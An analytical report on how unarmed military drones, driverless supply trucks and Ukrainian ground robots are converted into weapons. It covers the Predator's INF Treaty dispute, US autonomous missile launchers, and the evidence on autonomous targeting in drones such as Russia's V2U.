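The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Despite its name, the treaty also covered missiles with conventional warheads (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). It defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that, like an aeroplane, stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight path (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban applied to a ground-launched cruise missile in this range if it was also "a weapon-delivery vehicle".

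Taken literally, this definition covers an armed Predator. The aircraft had an engine and wings, carried no crew, took off from the ground, could fly far more than 500 kilometres and delivered a weapon. Under Article VII, if either country tested a cruise missile in flight for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. On this reading, the test of 16 February would have put the whole Predator fleet in a banned class, including aircraft that had only ever carried cameras.

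The United States replied in a State Department fact sheet, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), that the Predator was not a missile. It argued that the treaty used "missile" to mean a one-way system, so the ban did not cover a drone that returns and flies again. This argument was circulating before the first test. In August 2000, Cole wrote in *Warplanes* that an armed Predator was now considered legal because its designers meant it to return to base, although the Pentagon did not rule on the question until December.

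Russia kept to the literal reading. Its Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) insisted that heavy combat drones "fully come under the definition" and could carry out missions comparable to those of the banned missiles.

The American reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "missile". The treaty also measured a cruise missile's range to its "point of impact", which suggests that the negotiators had one-way flights in mind. But the Russian reading is closer to the words of the definition, which refers to a "vehicle" and does not require that the vehicle be destroyed. Armed drones were also known by 1987, since the Air Force had fired a missile from a remotely piloted Firebee drone in 1971, so the negotiators could have mentioned them.

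The ruling of December 2000 came from the Compliance Review Group, a Pentagon committee that checked new weapons against arms control treaties. Whittle reports the group's decision but not its reasons, which Scott (2001) gives second-hand in *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a short answer on an aviation website. Scott wrote that the State Department objected at first, and that the reviewers then decided the phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle" was specific enough to exclude armed drones, but warned that such aircraft might still count as cruise missiles in future. If he is right, the reasoning was weak, because an armed Predator does deliver weapons, and the later argument about one-way systems is better.

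Scott also believed that Russia had raised no serious objection. The Russian ministry dates its complaints to 2001, and according to the American fact sheet, Russia first raised the matter more than 15 years before 2017. In a July 2014 statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, the ministry complained publicly about American armed drones "which clearly fall under" the treaty's category of land-based cruise missiles. The ministry listed the complaint as unresolved in May 2019, and the US Department of Defense says the United States left the treaty on 2 August that year. The Pentagon's ruling had allowed the tests to go ahead, but the two governments never agreed on the definition.

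### The first shot

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a team led by Big Safari was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. On 7 October, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in a ground station at CIA headquarters in Virginia followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his home in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the American campaign, ordered a strike, and the crew's missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumed to be Omar's bodyguards.

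The Predator had become an armed platform in less than sixteen months without any change in who decided to attack. A general ordered the strike, and a crew watching the video carried it out. A month earlier, on 4 September, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had told senior officials that the armed Predator was not quite ready, and they were still divided over whether the CIA could legally use such a weapon.

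In December 2001 Jumper, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit Hellfire missiles to all Predators. In 2002, months after the aircraft had begun firing missiles in combat, the Air Force changed the Predator's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, with the M standing for multi-role.

General Atomics issued a press release about the February flight test, but the public learned of the armed flights over Afghanistan only a few weeks into the war. On the first night of the war, a second, unarmed Predator launched from Pakistan was also flying over the country. Because both aircraft were Predators, an observer would have had to see what was under the wings to tell which of the two could attack.

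### What a remotely piloted aircraft can show

It is fair to object that people controlled the Predator throughout, so its history may have little to do with autonomous vehicles.

The Predator's remote pilot made little difference to the conversion. An aircraft that flew itself would also need a strong enough wing, a launcher, a way to aim and software to connect them. Of the main changes, only the long-distance link was there for a remote crew, and newer combat drones that do more of their own flying may depend less on such a link. The remote pilot made no difference to the treaty dispute either. The treaty's definition used the word "unmanned", and neither government seems to have argued that a pilot on the ground took the Predator outside it.

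The objection is much stronger when applied to the decision to fire. The crew kept that decision partly because a Hellfire needed a laser spot and a person had to choose where to put it. To replace that person, the Air Force would have needed software that could recognise and select targets. The Predator's record therefore shows that an armed force can add missiles to a drone and leave the choice of target with people, but not whether the same force would have done so if reliable targeting software had been available.

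There are signs that it might not have. In June 2000 Jumper also considered the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile meant to attack by itself. His briefers ranked it below the Hellfire because it was technically riskier and would not enter production before 2007. Whittle mentions no objection to its autonomy. If it had been available, the crew might have decided only where to release it. In a plan published in 2009, the Air Force predicted that by 2047 it would have drones able to decide without human intervention when and whether to attack.

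## Driverless army trucks and the missile launchers built on them

The Predator's engineers had to strengthen its wings before it could carry a missile. Army trucks need less strengthening because they are built to haul heavy loads. Much of the difficulty in making a driverless launcher is getting the truck to drive with nobody aboard, and the US Army spent years on that problem for its supply convoys. In 2021 the Marine Corps adopted the Army's convoy software for a vehicle that fires anti-ship missiles.

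### How a truck drives itself

Engineers first fit the truck with a drive-by-wire kit, which lets a computer control the throttle, brakes and steering electronically. The kit the US Army tested on supply trucks could not control hydraulic brakes or a hydraulic throttle, according to Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021). With the kit and a video link, a soldier can already drive the truck remotely (teleoperation).

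To drive without that soldier, the truck has to detect its surroundings and determine its position. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a Harvard paper that urges the Pentagon to buy autonomous vehicles quickly, lists the usual equipment. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect the ground and obstacles. GPS gives the truck's position, and inertial navigation estimates it from the truck's acceleration and turning. If jamming blocks GPS, the more advanced vehicles can navigate using their cameras. Software combines these data and sends commands to the drive-by-wire kit.

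In leader-follower driving, a soldier drives the first truck and chooses the route, which makes the other trucks easier to automate. The lead truck lays an electronic trail of "breadcrumbs", and the uncrewed trucks behind drive from one breadcrumb to the next, copying what it did. Their software therefore doesn't need to interpret traffic. In the Army's trials, they stopped at a stop sign or turned left only if the lead truck had done so. If a truck broke down or the convoy was ambushed, a soldier could take over a follower, steer it round the obstacle and put it back on the trail.

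### The convoy trials

The Army wanted such convoys mainly because of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Evans in the trade site Army Technology, one person was killed or injured for every 24 fuel convoys at the height of the Afghan war.

He also described a joint American and British demonstration in Michigan in the late 2010s, the first in which the two countries' driverless trucks travelled in one convoy. A British six-tonne truck led two American Light Medium Tactical Vehicles at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). The following trucks set their own speed and steering using live data and preset GPS waypoints, while human drivers monitored them. The team also steered a small all-terrain vehicle through simulated missions with an adapted Xbox controller. Evans gave no distances or failure count, so the trial is evidence that the trucks could work together at low speed, but not that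 they were reliable.

In the United States, a convoy kit made by Lockheed Martin had logged over 55,000 test miles by November 2017, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Lockheed Martin Tests Autonomous System for Military Convoys* (2017). The Army's own programme, Expedient Leader Follower, began that year. It used Palletized Load System (PLS) trucks, which have ten wheels and a built-in arm for picking up and setting down a 16-ton container. Hambling, in *Frontline Tech*, calls the PLS the Army's main ammunition supply truck. Oshkosh, which makes the PLS, won a $49 million contract to fit an initial 70 autonomy kits, according to Microwave Journal's *US Army awards Oshkosh $49M to bring autonomous technology to battlefield*.

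Eighty trucks received kits. Sixty of them went to the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, which began a year-long demonstration in September 2020 and took the trucks out for three to five days each month. By October 2021 the company's convoys, typically one crewed truck and nine followers, had covered at least 2,000 miles under robotic control. If that total counts each truck's miles separately, it averages about 33 miles per truck.

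The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes a smaller convoy, with one leader and four uncrewed followers, that could drive "on any surface and in any conditions". That is hard to reconcile with the project officer's statement to Military Times that the system still needed hardening for rougher use. Neither account gives a failure rate. As late as autumn 2024, a general in charge of the Army's ground combat vehicles said that the Army's tests of robotic combat vehicles had not yet been truly off-road.

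The Army closed the programme in 2023 without putting the system into production. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reports that the Army paid the contractors to turn the trucks back into ordinary ones and then looked for a commercial replacement. It had Carnegie Robotics and Forterra build competing prototypes. In 2026 it chose Carnegie Robotics and aimed to give a unit its first trucks by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

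### Cargo trucks without a cab

The PLS trucks kept their cabs, so a soldier could still drive them. The Army is also funding supply vehicles without a driver's seat under a separate programme, Project Sustainment. American Rheinmetall received an 18-month contract on 31 July 2026, according to Grosswald's *American Rheinmetall Takes the US Army's Project Sustainment Award*. The truck maker Harbinger supplies the chassis and Forterra the driving software. Another partner provides an interface that takes spoken-style commands, so one soldier can direct more robots.

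According to Developments Today, summarising a report by the technology site New Atlas, a truck without a cab to house and protect a driver can be lower and cheaper, and an army can accept losing some of them near the front. Hybrid engines let the trucks switch to quiet electric drive on the dangerous part of the route.

Ten days after the Rheinmetall contract, Stratom (2026), a Colorado robotics company, announced that its own team had won a Project Sustainment contract. Its vehicle is meant to carry supplies and generate electricity for forward units, and it also uses Forterra's AutoDrive software. Both contracts are for unarmed vehicles, but in Defence Industry Europe's *American Rheinmetall and Harbinger partner on robotic ground vehicles*, Rheinmetall and Harbinger present drive-by-wire vehicles of this kind as a faster way to build combat robots as well as supply robots.

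### ROGUE-Fires

By then, the Marine Corps had been replacing vehicle cabs with missile launchers for several years. Its Remotely Operated Ground Unit for Expeditionary Fires (ROGUE-Fires) is based on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured four-wheel-drive made by Oshkosh. Oshkosh removes the cab and adds a launcher that a crew can fire remotely (Marine Corps Times, *Marine Corps missile truck first to be produced with off road autonomy*, 2025). Each vehicle carries up to two Naval Strike Missiles, which have a range of 135 nautical miles (250 km), according to Trevithick and Altman's *Marines Want Naval Strike Missiles With Double The Range* (2026). In a 2021 exercise in Hawaii, a missile from a ROGUE-Fires vehicle hit a target at sea.

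*Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires* (Aliotta, 2021), an article on the Army's website, reported that the missile launcher drove on the same version of the Robotic Technology Kernel as the Army's leader-follower supply trucks. The kernel is a government-owned library of driving behaviours. Bernie Theisen, the robotics chief at the centre that developed it, said the Marines could update seamlessly to a newer version with behaviours from another resupply programme. An improvement written for a supply truck could therefore end up in a missile launcher.

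The Marines later replaced that software with AutoDrive, a commercial product that has also driven both kinds of vehicle. In January 2025 they ordered a $29.9 million upgrade for 48 ROGUE-Fires vehicles, according to Shephard's *New ROGUE-Fires contract moves programme forward*. The upgrade adds AutoDrive and newer sensors. Forterra, which makes AutoDrive, built the autonomy kits for the Army's leader-follower trucks when it was called Robotic Research. It also supplies AutoDrive for both 2026 cargo contracts, and small unarmed vehicles in Ukraine use the software to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded.

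Roaten, writing for the defence publisher Janes, says the upgrade improves obstacle avoidance, automatic driving and waypoint navigation. All of these concern movement. The missile has its own launcher unit and fire-control system.

Launchers and supply trucks do not have to keep sharing software. The Army's PLS trucks will run on Carnegie Robotics' system, and in 2026 the Marines also tried a kit from a third company, Overland AI, on ROGUE-Fires. But the same few companies sell to both kinds of programme, and some of them came from civilian trucking. Luber and Navas point out that the software that drives these companies' highway trucks also worked in a military pickup. A rule that restricted driving software because launchers use it would also restrict supply trucks and civilian lorries.

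Oshkosh has called the vehicle "payload agnostic". According to Naval News' *Rogue Fires Unmanned JLTV Pitched to the U.S. Army* (2024), concepts and prototypes have included an unarmed logistics version and versions with a howitzer, artillery rockets or launch tubes of a type used on warships.

The missile-carrying version went into production first. Oshkosh received the initial production contract for it in September 2023, a few months after the Army had confirmed that its driverless supply trucks would not enter production. By 2025, ROGUE-Fires was one of the few autonomous vehicles of any kind that the Pentagon had in production, according to Luber and Navas. Officials usually predict the opposite order, with transport ahead of weapons. One likely reason for the difference is that the Army had decided to start again with commercial suppliers, which delayed its trucks by several years.

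### The Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher

The Army began work on its own driverless launcher in February 2020, when Congress added money to find out whether soldiers could drive and fire a HIMARS remotely. HIMARS is a truck that fires guided rockets, normally with a crew in the cab. *Army developing new iterations of autonomous missile launcher* (Skelley, 2025) quotes the project's leader, Lucas Hunter, calling HIMARS "100% manual". The order to fire arrives digitally, but the crew must drive the truck and launch the rockets using switches, buttons and a keyboard.

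Hunter's team borrowed a HIMARS and had to return it exactly as they had received it, so they could not drill or weld. They had a working robotic version by the summer of 2021, when it fired successfully in front of generals. Over the next few years they turned it into a launcher with no cab, the Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher. In April 2024 it fired six practice rockets in a test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, three of them in quick succession on the final day.

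*Army uses human-machine integration to boost mass fires* (Southerland, 2024) describes a test in which a missile launcher drove by teleoperation, by waypoints and in convoy, the same three modes the Army wants from its supply trucks. The launcher moved by itself from a hiding place to a firing point and then turned as instructed, while a remote gunner sent the commands to fire.

These accounts do not name the launcher's driving software, but the link to the supply trucks is fairly strong because the same centre made the launcher robotic and ran the leader-follower trials. Aliotta also reported in 2021 that the centre's kernel was in all of the Army's ground robots.

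The Army has since renamed the project the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (CAML) and redesigned it around parts that different companies can supply. In December 2025 it sent industry three separate requests, for a self-driving truck, a pallet carrying missiles and launch electronics, and a company to join the two (DefenseScoop, *Army issues RFIs for Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher program*, 2025). In August 2026 the Georgia Tech Research Institute won the integration contract, worth up to $33.4 million. The Army's announcement, *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026), describes this approach as "decoupling" the vehicle from its munitions. It also says that the project is still a prototype demonstration and that the Army has not decided to produce it.

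For a time the Army planned to use its supply truck as the launcher's chassis. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army asks industry to prototype mobile air-carried missile launchers* (2025) reports that the heavy version was to use the M1075 PLS or a similar truck. The 41st Transportation Company had tested the M1075, according to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*. But the Army then found the vehicles companies offered too heavy and put a medium version first, with a limit of 36,000 pounds (16 tonnes) when loaded. Defense Daily reported in October 2026 that the heavy version would not start until around 2028 or 2029, so the Army may never use exactly the same truck to carry supplies and launch missiles.

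### A supply truck and a launcher compared

The comparison below covers a driverless supply truck and a CAML launcher. The launcher entries combine what the earlier prototype did in 2024 with what the Army has asked companies to build.

| Function | Driverless supply truck | Driverless launcher | Common or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working the throttle, brakes and steering | Drive-by-wire kit | Drive-by-wire kit | Common |
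| Sensing and navigation | Cameras, radar, lidar, GPS, inertial navigation | The same kinds of equipment | Common |
| Driving modes | Teleoperation, waypoints, convoy | Teleoperation, waypoints, convoy | Common |
| Communications | Link to the lead truck or a remote driver | The same, plus a channel for fire commands | Mostly common |
| Loading | Arm lifts a container on and off | Arm lifts a munitions pallet on and off | Common |
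| Aiming | None | Truck turns as instructed, pallet raises the missiles to the firing angle | Added |
| Fire control | None | Electronics on the pallet receive the mission and launch the missile | Added |
| Arming | None | Safety devices in the launcher and the missile | Added |
| Launch authority | None | A commander orders the shot and a remote gunner sends the command | Added |

Five of the nine functions are common or mostly common, and the four added ones all concern firing the missile. The Army has published little about arming, but a missile generally has safety devices that keep its warhead from detonating until it is well clear of the launcher. A supply truck doesn't need these devices, even when it carries missiles. The Army's 2025 plans included an autonomous resupply vehicle that would carry missile pods to the launcher and load them but could not fire them.

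Nearly all the added equipment is on the pallet. ExecutiveGov reports that the pallet has to hold all the munitions and launcher electronics and fit onto a vehicle that another company develops separately. Launch authority depends on orders and on who holds the controls, not on equipment. In this design, the physical boundary between an unarmed and an armed platform is the joint between truck and pallet, which is much clearer than the boundary in the Predator, where engineers had altered the wing, the camera turret and the flight software.

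The line between unarmed and armed trucks is also easier to cross. The Army asked for a truck that could load and unload its pallets "with no human intervention". Such a truck could drive to a depot unarmed, pick up a pallet of missiles and leave armed with nobody present. An inspector who found it empty in the morning could not tell from that what it carried in the afternoon.

An inspector might still be able to identify a launcher by its physical features. The Army wants a launcher chassis that stays stable while a heavy load tilts upwards and shifts its weight, which an ordinary cargo truck does not need. Connections for launch commands would be another sign. But if the Army bought one model for both jobs, every supply truck would have the launcher's frame and wiring, and an inspector would have to treat them all as possible launchers. A missing cab used to be a sign as well, but the cargo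 vehicles of 2026 are also losing their cabs.

### Whether a remote crew makes the difference

Both ROGUE-Fires and the Army's launcher drive themselves, but people do the firing. Directive 3000.09 therefore classes them as semi-autonomous weapons, which need no senior review. It is harder to settle whether putting a missile launcher on a driverless truck crosses an important line.

Taking the crew out of a missile launcher arguably does not change who decides on an attack. A HIMARS crew receives its missions from elsewhere and does not choose or see its target, which may be tens or hundreds of kilometres away. Moving the gunner out of the cab therefore protects that person from enemy fire without losing any view of the target. The missile has not changed either, since crewed Navy ships also carry the Naval Strike Missile, and whatever it does by itself after launch does not depend on the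 truck being driverless. General Rory Crooks, who directed the Army's long-range fires modernisation, described the same division of work, in which people would decide how to use the ground to accomplish the mission and machines would take on the burden and risk of carrying it out.

The first argument for the opposite answer is that driverless trucks let an army use more launchers and put them closer to the enemy, because the need for crews has always limited both. Southerland reports that the Army's launcher could triple the number of missiles ready to fire, "potentially without commensurate increase in personnel". If one gunner ends up responsible for several launchers, each shot will also get less of that gunner's attention. The Army has not announced that it will assign several launchers to one gunner, but the makers of the supply robots already advertise that one soldier can direct more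 machines.

The radio link is a more serious problem. El Español's *EEUU cambia las reglas de la guerra* (2026) reports that Overland AI's kit drove a ROGUE-Fires prototype over mixed terrain for several hours without manual supervision. The aim was a vehicle that could keep moving when an enemy had jammed its radio and GPS, which the project's leaders expect to be normal for the Marines. But a launcher that can drive to its firing point without a radio link still needs one to receive a fire command. The Marines could accept that it will sometimes arrive and be unable to fire, or keep a crew close enough for a short-range link, which puts people back in danger. Or they could let software fire at targets that meet set criteria. Jamming would not create a need for that last option on a crewed HIMARS, because the crew who fire it travel with it.

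The change to the firing controls matters even more. An ordinary HIMARS fires only when someone in the cab works the controls by hand. To fire it from a distance, engineers had to replace those controls with electronic commands. The CAML pallet is likewise meant to launch "on command via external interfaces", and it would respond the same way whether a gunner or a program sent the command. A person still decides whether to fire, but that now depends on orders, software settings and a working link, because the machine no longer needs anyone to operate it by hand.

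In the published accounts, people have given the command to fire, so neither launcher has been given that authority. But a physical obstacle to handing it over is gone, and an army could now do so without changing anything visible on the truck. Outsiders already have trouble telling whether a person or the software controls firing. El Español's headline announced a launcher that "manoeuvres and fires alone", but the article described a driving test.

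## Ground robots in Ukraine

The American driverless launchers have so far fired only in tests and exercises, but Ukraine's armed forces use thousands of much smaller ground robots in daily combat. Most carry supplies, but soldiers have put guns and bombs on the same models. Russian jamming of the radio links gives the Ukrainians a practical reason to hand more of the work to software, and jamming gives Russia the same reason to automate its drones.

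### Supplies out, wounded back

Small attack drones have made the last 10 to 15 km before the front line too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies move from trucks to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Ground robots take over where the route becomes too risky for conventional vehicles.

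One widely used model is the TerMIT, a tracked robot made by the Ukrainian company Tencore. It is 1.5 metres long, weighs 280 kg, has a range of 20 km and carries up to 300 kg at up to 10 km/h. NV (2025) gave its price as about $13,000. Its crew is a robot operator, an aerial drone operator, an explosives technician and a driver, according to ITC.ua's *Performing tasks on the front lines without putting people at risk*. A soldier quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said his unit had sent one TerMIT on 18 supply runs in a month. The robot spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per run.

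Evacuating a soldier by robot can take many hours or several attempts. In March 2026 a robot called the Bizon drove about 12 km each way near Pokrovsk to fetch a wounded soldier, along a route that commanders thought too heavily mined for a normal vehicle. The trip took twelve hours. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. In another case Bidochko reports, Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to a soldier who was trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back.

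Operators steer most of these machines remotely, so they are uncrewed but not autonomous. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade across obstacles that stop wheeled and tracked robots, and predicts that robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

### Missions, fleet and losses

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. The ministry takes the figures from e-points, a system that verifies missions and gives units points to spend on equipment, so units have a good reason to record every success. The system logs successful missions, so the total does not show how many robots never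 arrived.

Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Partway through 2026, the ministry announced that it had contracted more than 22,000 since January, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). That implies it contracted about 11,000 in 2025, fewer than the 15,000 reported delivered. The two sources may be counting different things, since units also get robots outside the ministry's contracts. President Zelensky's goal for 2026 was 50,000. None of these numbers shows how many robots are working on a given day.

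Ukraine does not seem to have published its total ground robot losses. Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day, or roughly 60 to 150 a month at that rate. According to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026), the ministry claims that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, and that specialists checked a video of each hit.

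Reports differ widely on how many casualties robots evacuate. An officer told the Kyiv Post that robots evacuate about 80 per cent of his brigade's combat casualties, and the 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. But UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that soldiers from another unit put the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 per cent. The lower figure may include ambulance journeys far behind the front. The brigades that talk to journalists are also unusually well equipped. A battalion commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* said most brigades had no working ground-robot unit.

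Combat is a small part of what ground robots do in Ukraine. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, it accounts for 2 per cent of their tasks. Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 robots, said in July 2026 that "a very small number" were in combat roles but that combat missions were increasing every month (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). Roaten reports that Ukraine has used the cargo and casualty version of the Estonian THeMIS robot since 2022 and that the manufacturer planned to add an armed version later.

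### From cargo to guns and bombs

The TerMIT's tracked chassis can carry either supplies or a weapon station, according to *Iron soldiers* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. For the armed version, Tencore worked with another Ukrainian company, Frontline Robotics, which makes the remotely controlled Burya turret. Militarnyi's *Burya RWS and TerMIT tracked platform combined into a single combat system* describes the result, a TerMIT with an American Mk 19 grenade launcher. Mezha reports that the newer TerMIT 2.0 can also take a module that lays anti-tank mines.

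Most of the equipment added to arm a ground robot is in the turret. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), engineers attach a machine gun with brackets that don't affect the vehicle's body, and the only mechanical change to the gun is an electric trigger. Electric motors aim the gun, and in more advanced turrets, software corrects for distance, wind, ammunition type and the target's movement. Heavier weapons are harder to fit, because a large machine gun requires a reinforced turret and stiff dampers, and a grenade launcher's recoil can destabilise a light robot.

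The NUMO, a robot that also carries 300 kg, can do several jobs with the same chassis. Its maker offers a tipping cargo bed, a barbed-wire dispenser and mounts for two kinds of machine gun made by another company, according to dev.ua's *The Numo NRC was equipped with interchangeable modules*.

Both factories and field units do the conversions. dev.ua's *Frontline Robotics and BUREVII combined the Burya turret and the ARDAL NRC* reports that customers can buy the turret and the ARDAL robot separately or already joined. Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade adapts several models itself and operates a TerMIT with a 40 mm grenade launcher, according to Ukrinform's *Platoon commander explains how Ukraine’s 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade adapts ground drones*. Ukrainian troops modify most of the robots they receive, though often for reasons other than adding weapons. In Gulf Today's *Ukraine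 using robots as it faces shortage of soldiers* (2025), one soldier says his team reworks the controls so that Russian jamming does not cut the connection.

No manufacturer or unit seems to have published how long it takes to arm a cargo robot. Frontline Robotics advertises "rapid integration", and Ukrainska Pravda reports that the brackets allow quick changes of weapon, but neither gives a time. Fitting a finished turret to a chassis designed for it is presumably much faster than the eight months it took to arm the Predator.

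Turning a robot into a bomb needs even less equipment. Olexander Yabchanka, head of robotic systems in a Ukrainian battalion, said that his unit has no separate types of robot. The soldiers fit a protective capsule to evacuate a casualty, and attach a bomb to the same machine to destroy a Russian position (Charter97, 2026). In an attack by the 3rd Assault Brigade, one robot loaded with MON-90 mines blew up a Russian position before the infantry moved. A second robot drove alongside the soldiers and attacked on command.

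The robot bombs complicate any rule based on payload. A robot delivering mines to a trench is a supply vehicle, but it becomes a weapon if soldiers connect the same mines to a remote detonator, even though its load looks almost the same. Gun turrets are easier to recognise, but soldiers camouflage them. According to a turret manufacturer, Ukrainian troops once intercepted a radio report in which Russian soldiers mistook a single disguised robot attacking them for large armoured vehicles.

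Russia also converts its robots. *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV* (Fiorenza, 2026) describes images from March and April 2026 of the Kuryer towing a supply trailer, carrying an automatic mortar and firing rockets.

### Who decides to fire

A ground robot can carry a gun turret while a human still decides when to fire. Ukrainian turrets can watch a sector, detect movement or heat, track what they find and alert the operator, but a human controls the firing, partly to avoid hitting friendly troops. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldiers beside it. Its operators controlled it remotely, and it was out of action every 48 hours for maintenance and reloading.

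Makar, who commands a ground-robot company in the 3rd Assault Brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that an operator can mark the boundaries of a wooded area for a grenade-launcher turret. If infantry are moving there, he said, the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". He may have meant that the operator orders fire on the area and the software spreads the grenades across it. But if the turret waits for movement and then opens fire without another command, it is an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

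Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology incubator, was also unclear about whether turrets that shoot down drones fire on their own. He first told Altman (2026), in *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal*, that the software gives the operator recommendations. Altman then asked whether the systems measure a target's distance, height and speed and open fire on their own. Hrytseniuk answered "Yes" and declined to give technical details. He may have been agreeing only that the systems take these measurements. As with the American launchers, an outsider cannot tell by looking at the turret whether it fires on its own.

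### How jamming moves software along the kill chain

Jamming can block the satellite signal a machine uses to find its position, or the link that carries video to the operator and commands back. Software can compensate for the loss of either, but it has to take over different tasks in each case.

Without satellite navigation, a machine needs another way to find its position. Before one Ukrainian combat mission in 2026, soldiers scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it. The robot then drove nearly 20 km without operator intervention, an example of mobility autonomy. It used cameras and other sensors to navigate and detect obstacles.

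The next step is to keep tracking a target that an operator has already chosen. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, does this with a camera and a small computer. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that once the operator locks onto a target, the software follows the moving, high-contrast shape in the picture and corrects the drone's course. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone still completes the attack. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya version in September 2025. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous under the US definition, and even the 2012 US rule on link loss would have let it finish an attack on a target already selected.

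Selecting a new target requires a different kind of software from following one already chosen. The Molniya's program does not have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, because a person has already picked the target. A drone that searches by itself has to recognise types of object and apply a rule for choosing among them. An army can therefore adopt target-holding while still lacking much of what target selection requires.

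### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones had software that could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact.

The Spiderweb attack is well established, but the software's role in it is much less certain. Just Security describes what the drones were equipped to do, but this does not establish that any of them lost its link and finished an attack alone. If one did, its classification would depend on what "prioritise" meant. A drone that ranked aircraft within the group its operator had chosen would still be a semi-autonomous weapon, while one that abandoned this group and found another would have selected its own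 target. Parked aircraft are easier to define as a group than a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, so Spiderweb fits best as an example of software keeping to a target a person has chosen, with some room to choose within a group.

### The V2U

There is better evidence that Russia's V2U, a small loitering munition, selects targets. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) summarises the findings that Ukrainian military intelligence published on 9 June 2025. CSIS later drew on Ukrainian examinations of other intercepted drones. The table groups the findings by how directly the evidence supports them.

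| Statement about the V2U | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module | Parts that Ukrainian specialists found in captured drones | Physical evidence, reported by Ukraine |
| Drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, and those from October and November had none | Examination of captured drones | Physical evidence, reported by Ukraine |
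| It navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs | Parts found, including only one GPS module | Inference, which Ukrainian intelligence marked "presumably" |
| It searches for and selects its own targets | Onboard computer, reported software and observed behaviour | Ukrainian claim, which CSIS judges likely |
| Drones recognise one another by marks painted on their wings | Images of the drones | Inference that CSIS says it cannot confirm |

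The most important detail is that the drone has no modem. Without any external link, an operator cannot steer it or approve a target after launch. This does not prove that the software chooses targets, because the drone could also fly to fixed coordinates. The evidence for target selection is the combination of a powerful computer and an image-recognition program that reportedly identifies vehicles, infrastructure and people.

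CSIS also cites a May 2025 incident as a sign of autonomous target selection. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. However, the drones intercepted in the following two months still had modems, and the June report described manual control through the mobile network, so an operator could have directed the May attack. The later drones without modems are stronger evidence of autonomous target selection.

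Specialists disagree about how autonomous the V2U is. CSIS concludes in this study that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, a stronger claim than it made in *Defining Autonomy*. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Most of the physical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage but also has an interest in publicizing Russian weapons that endanger civilians.

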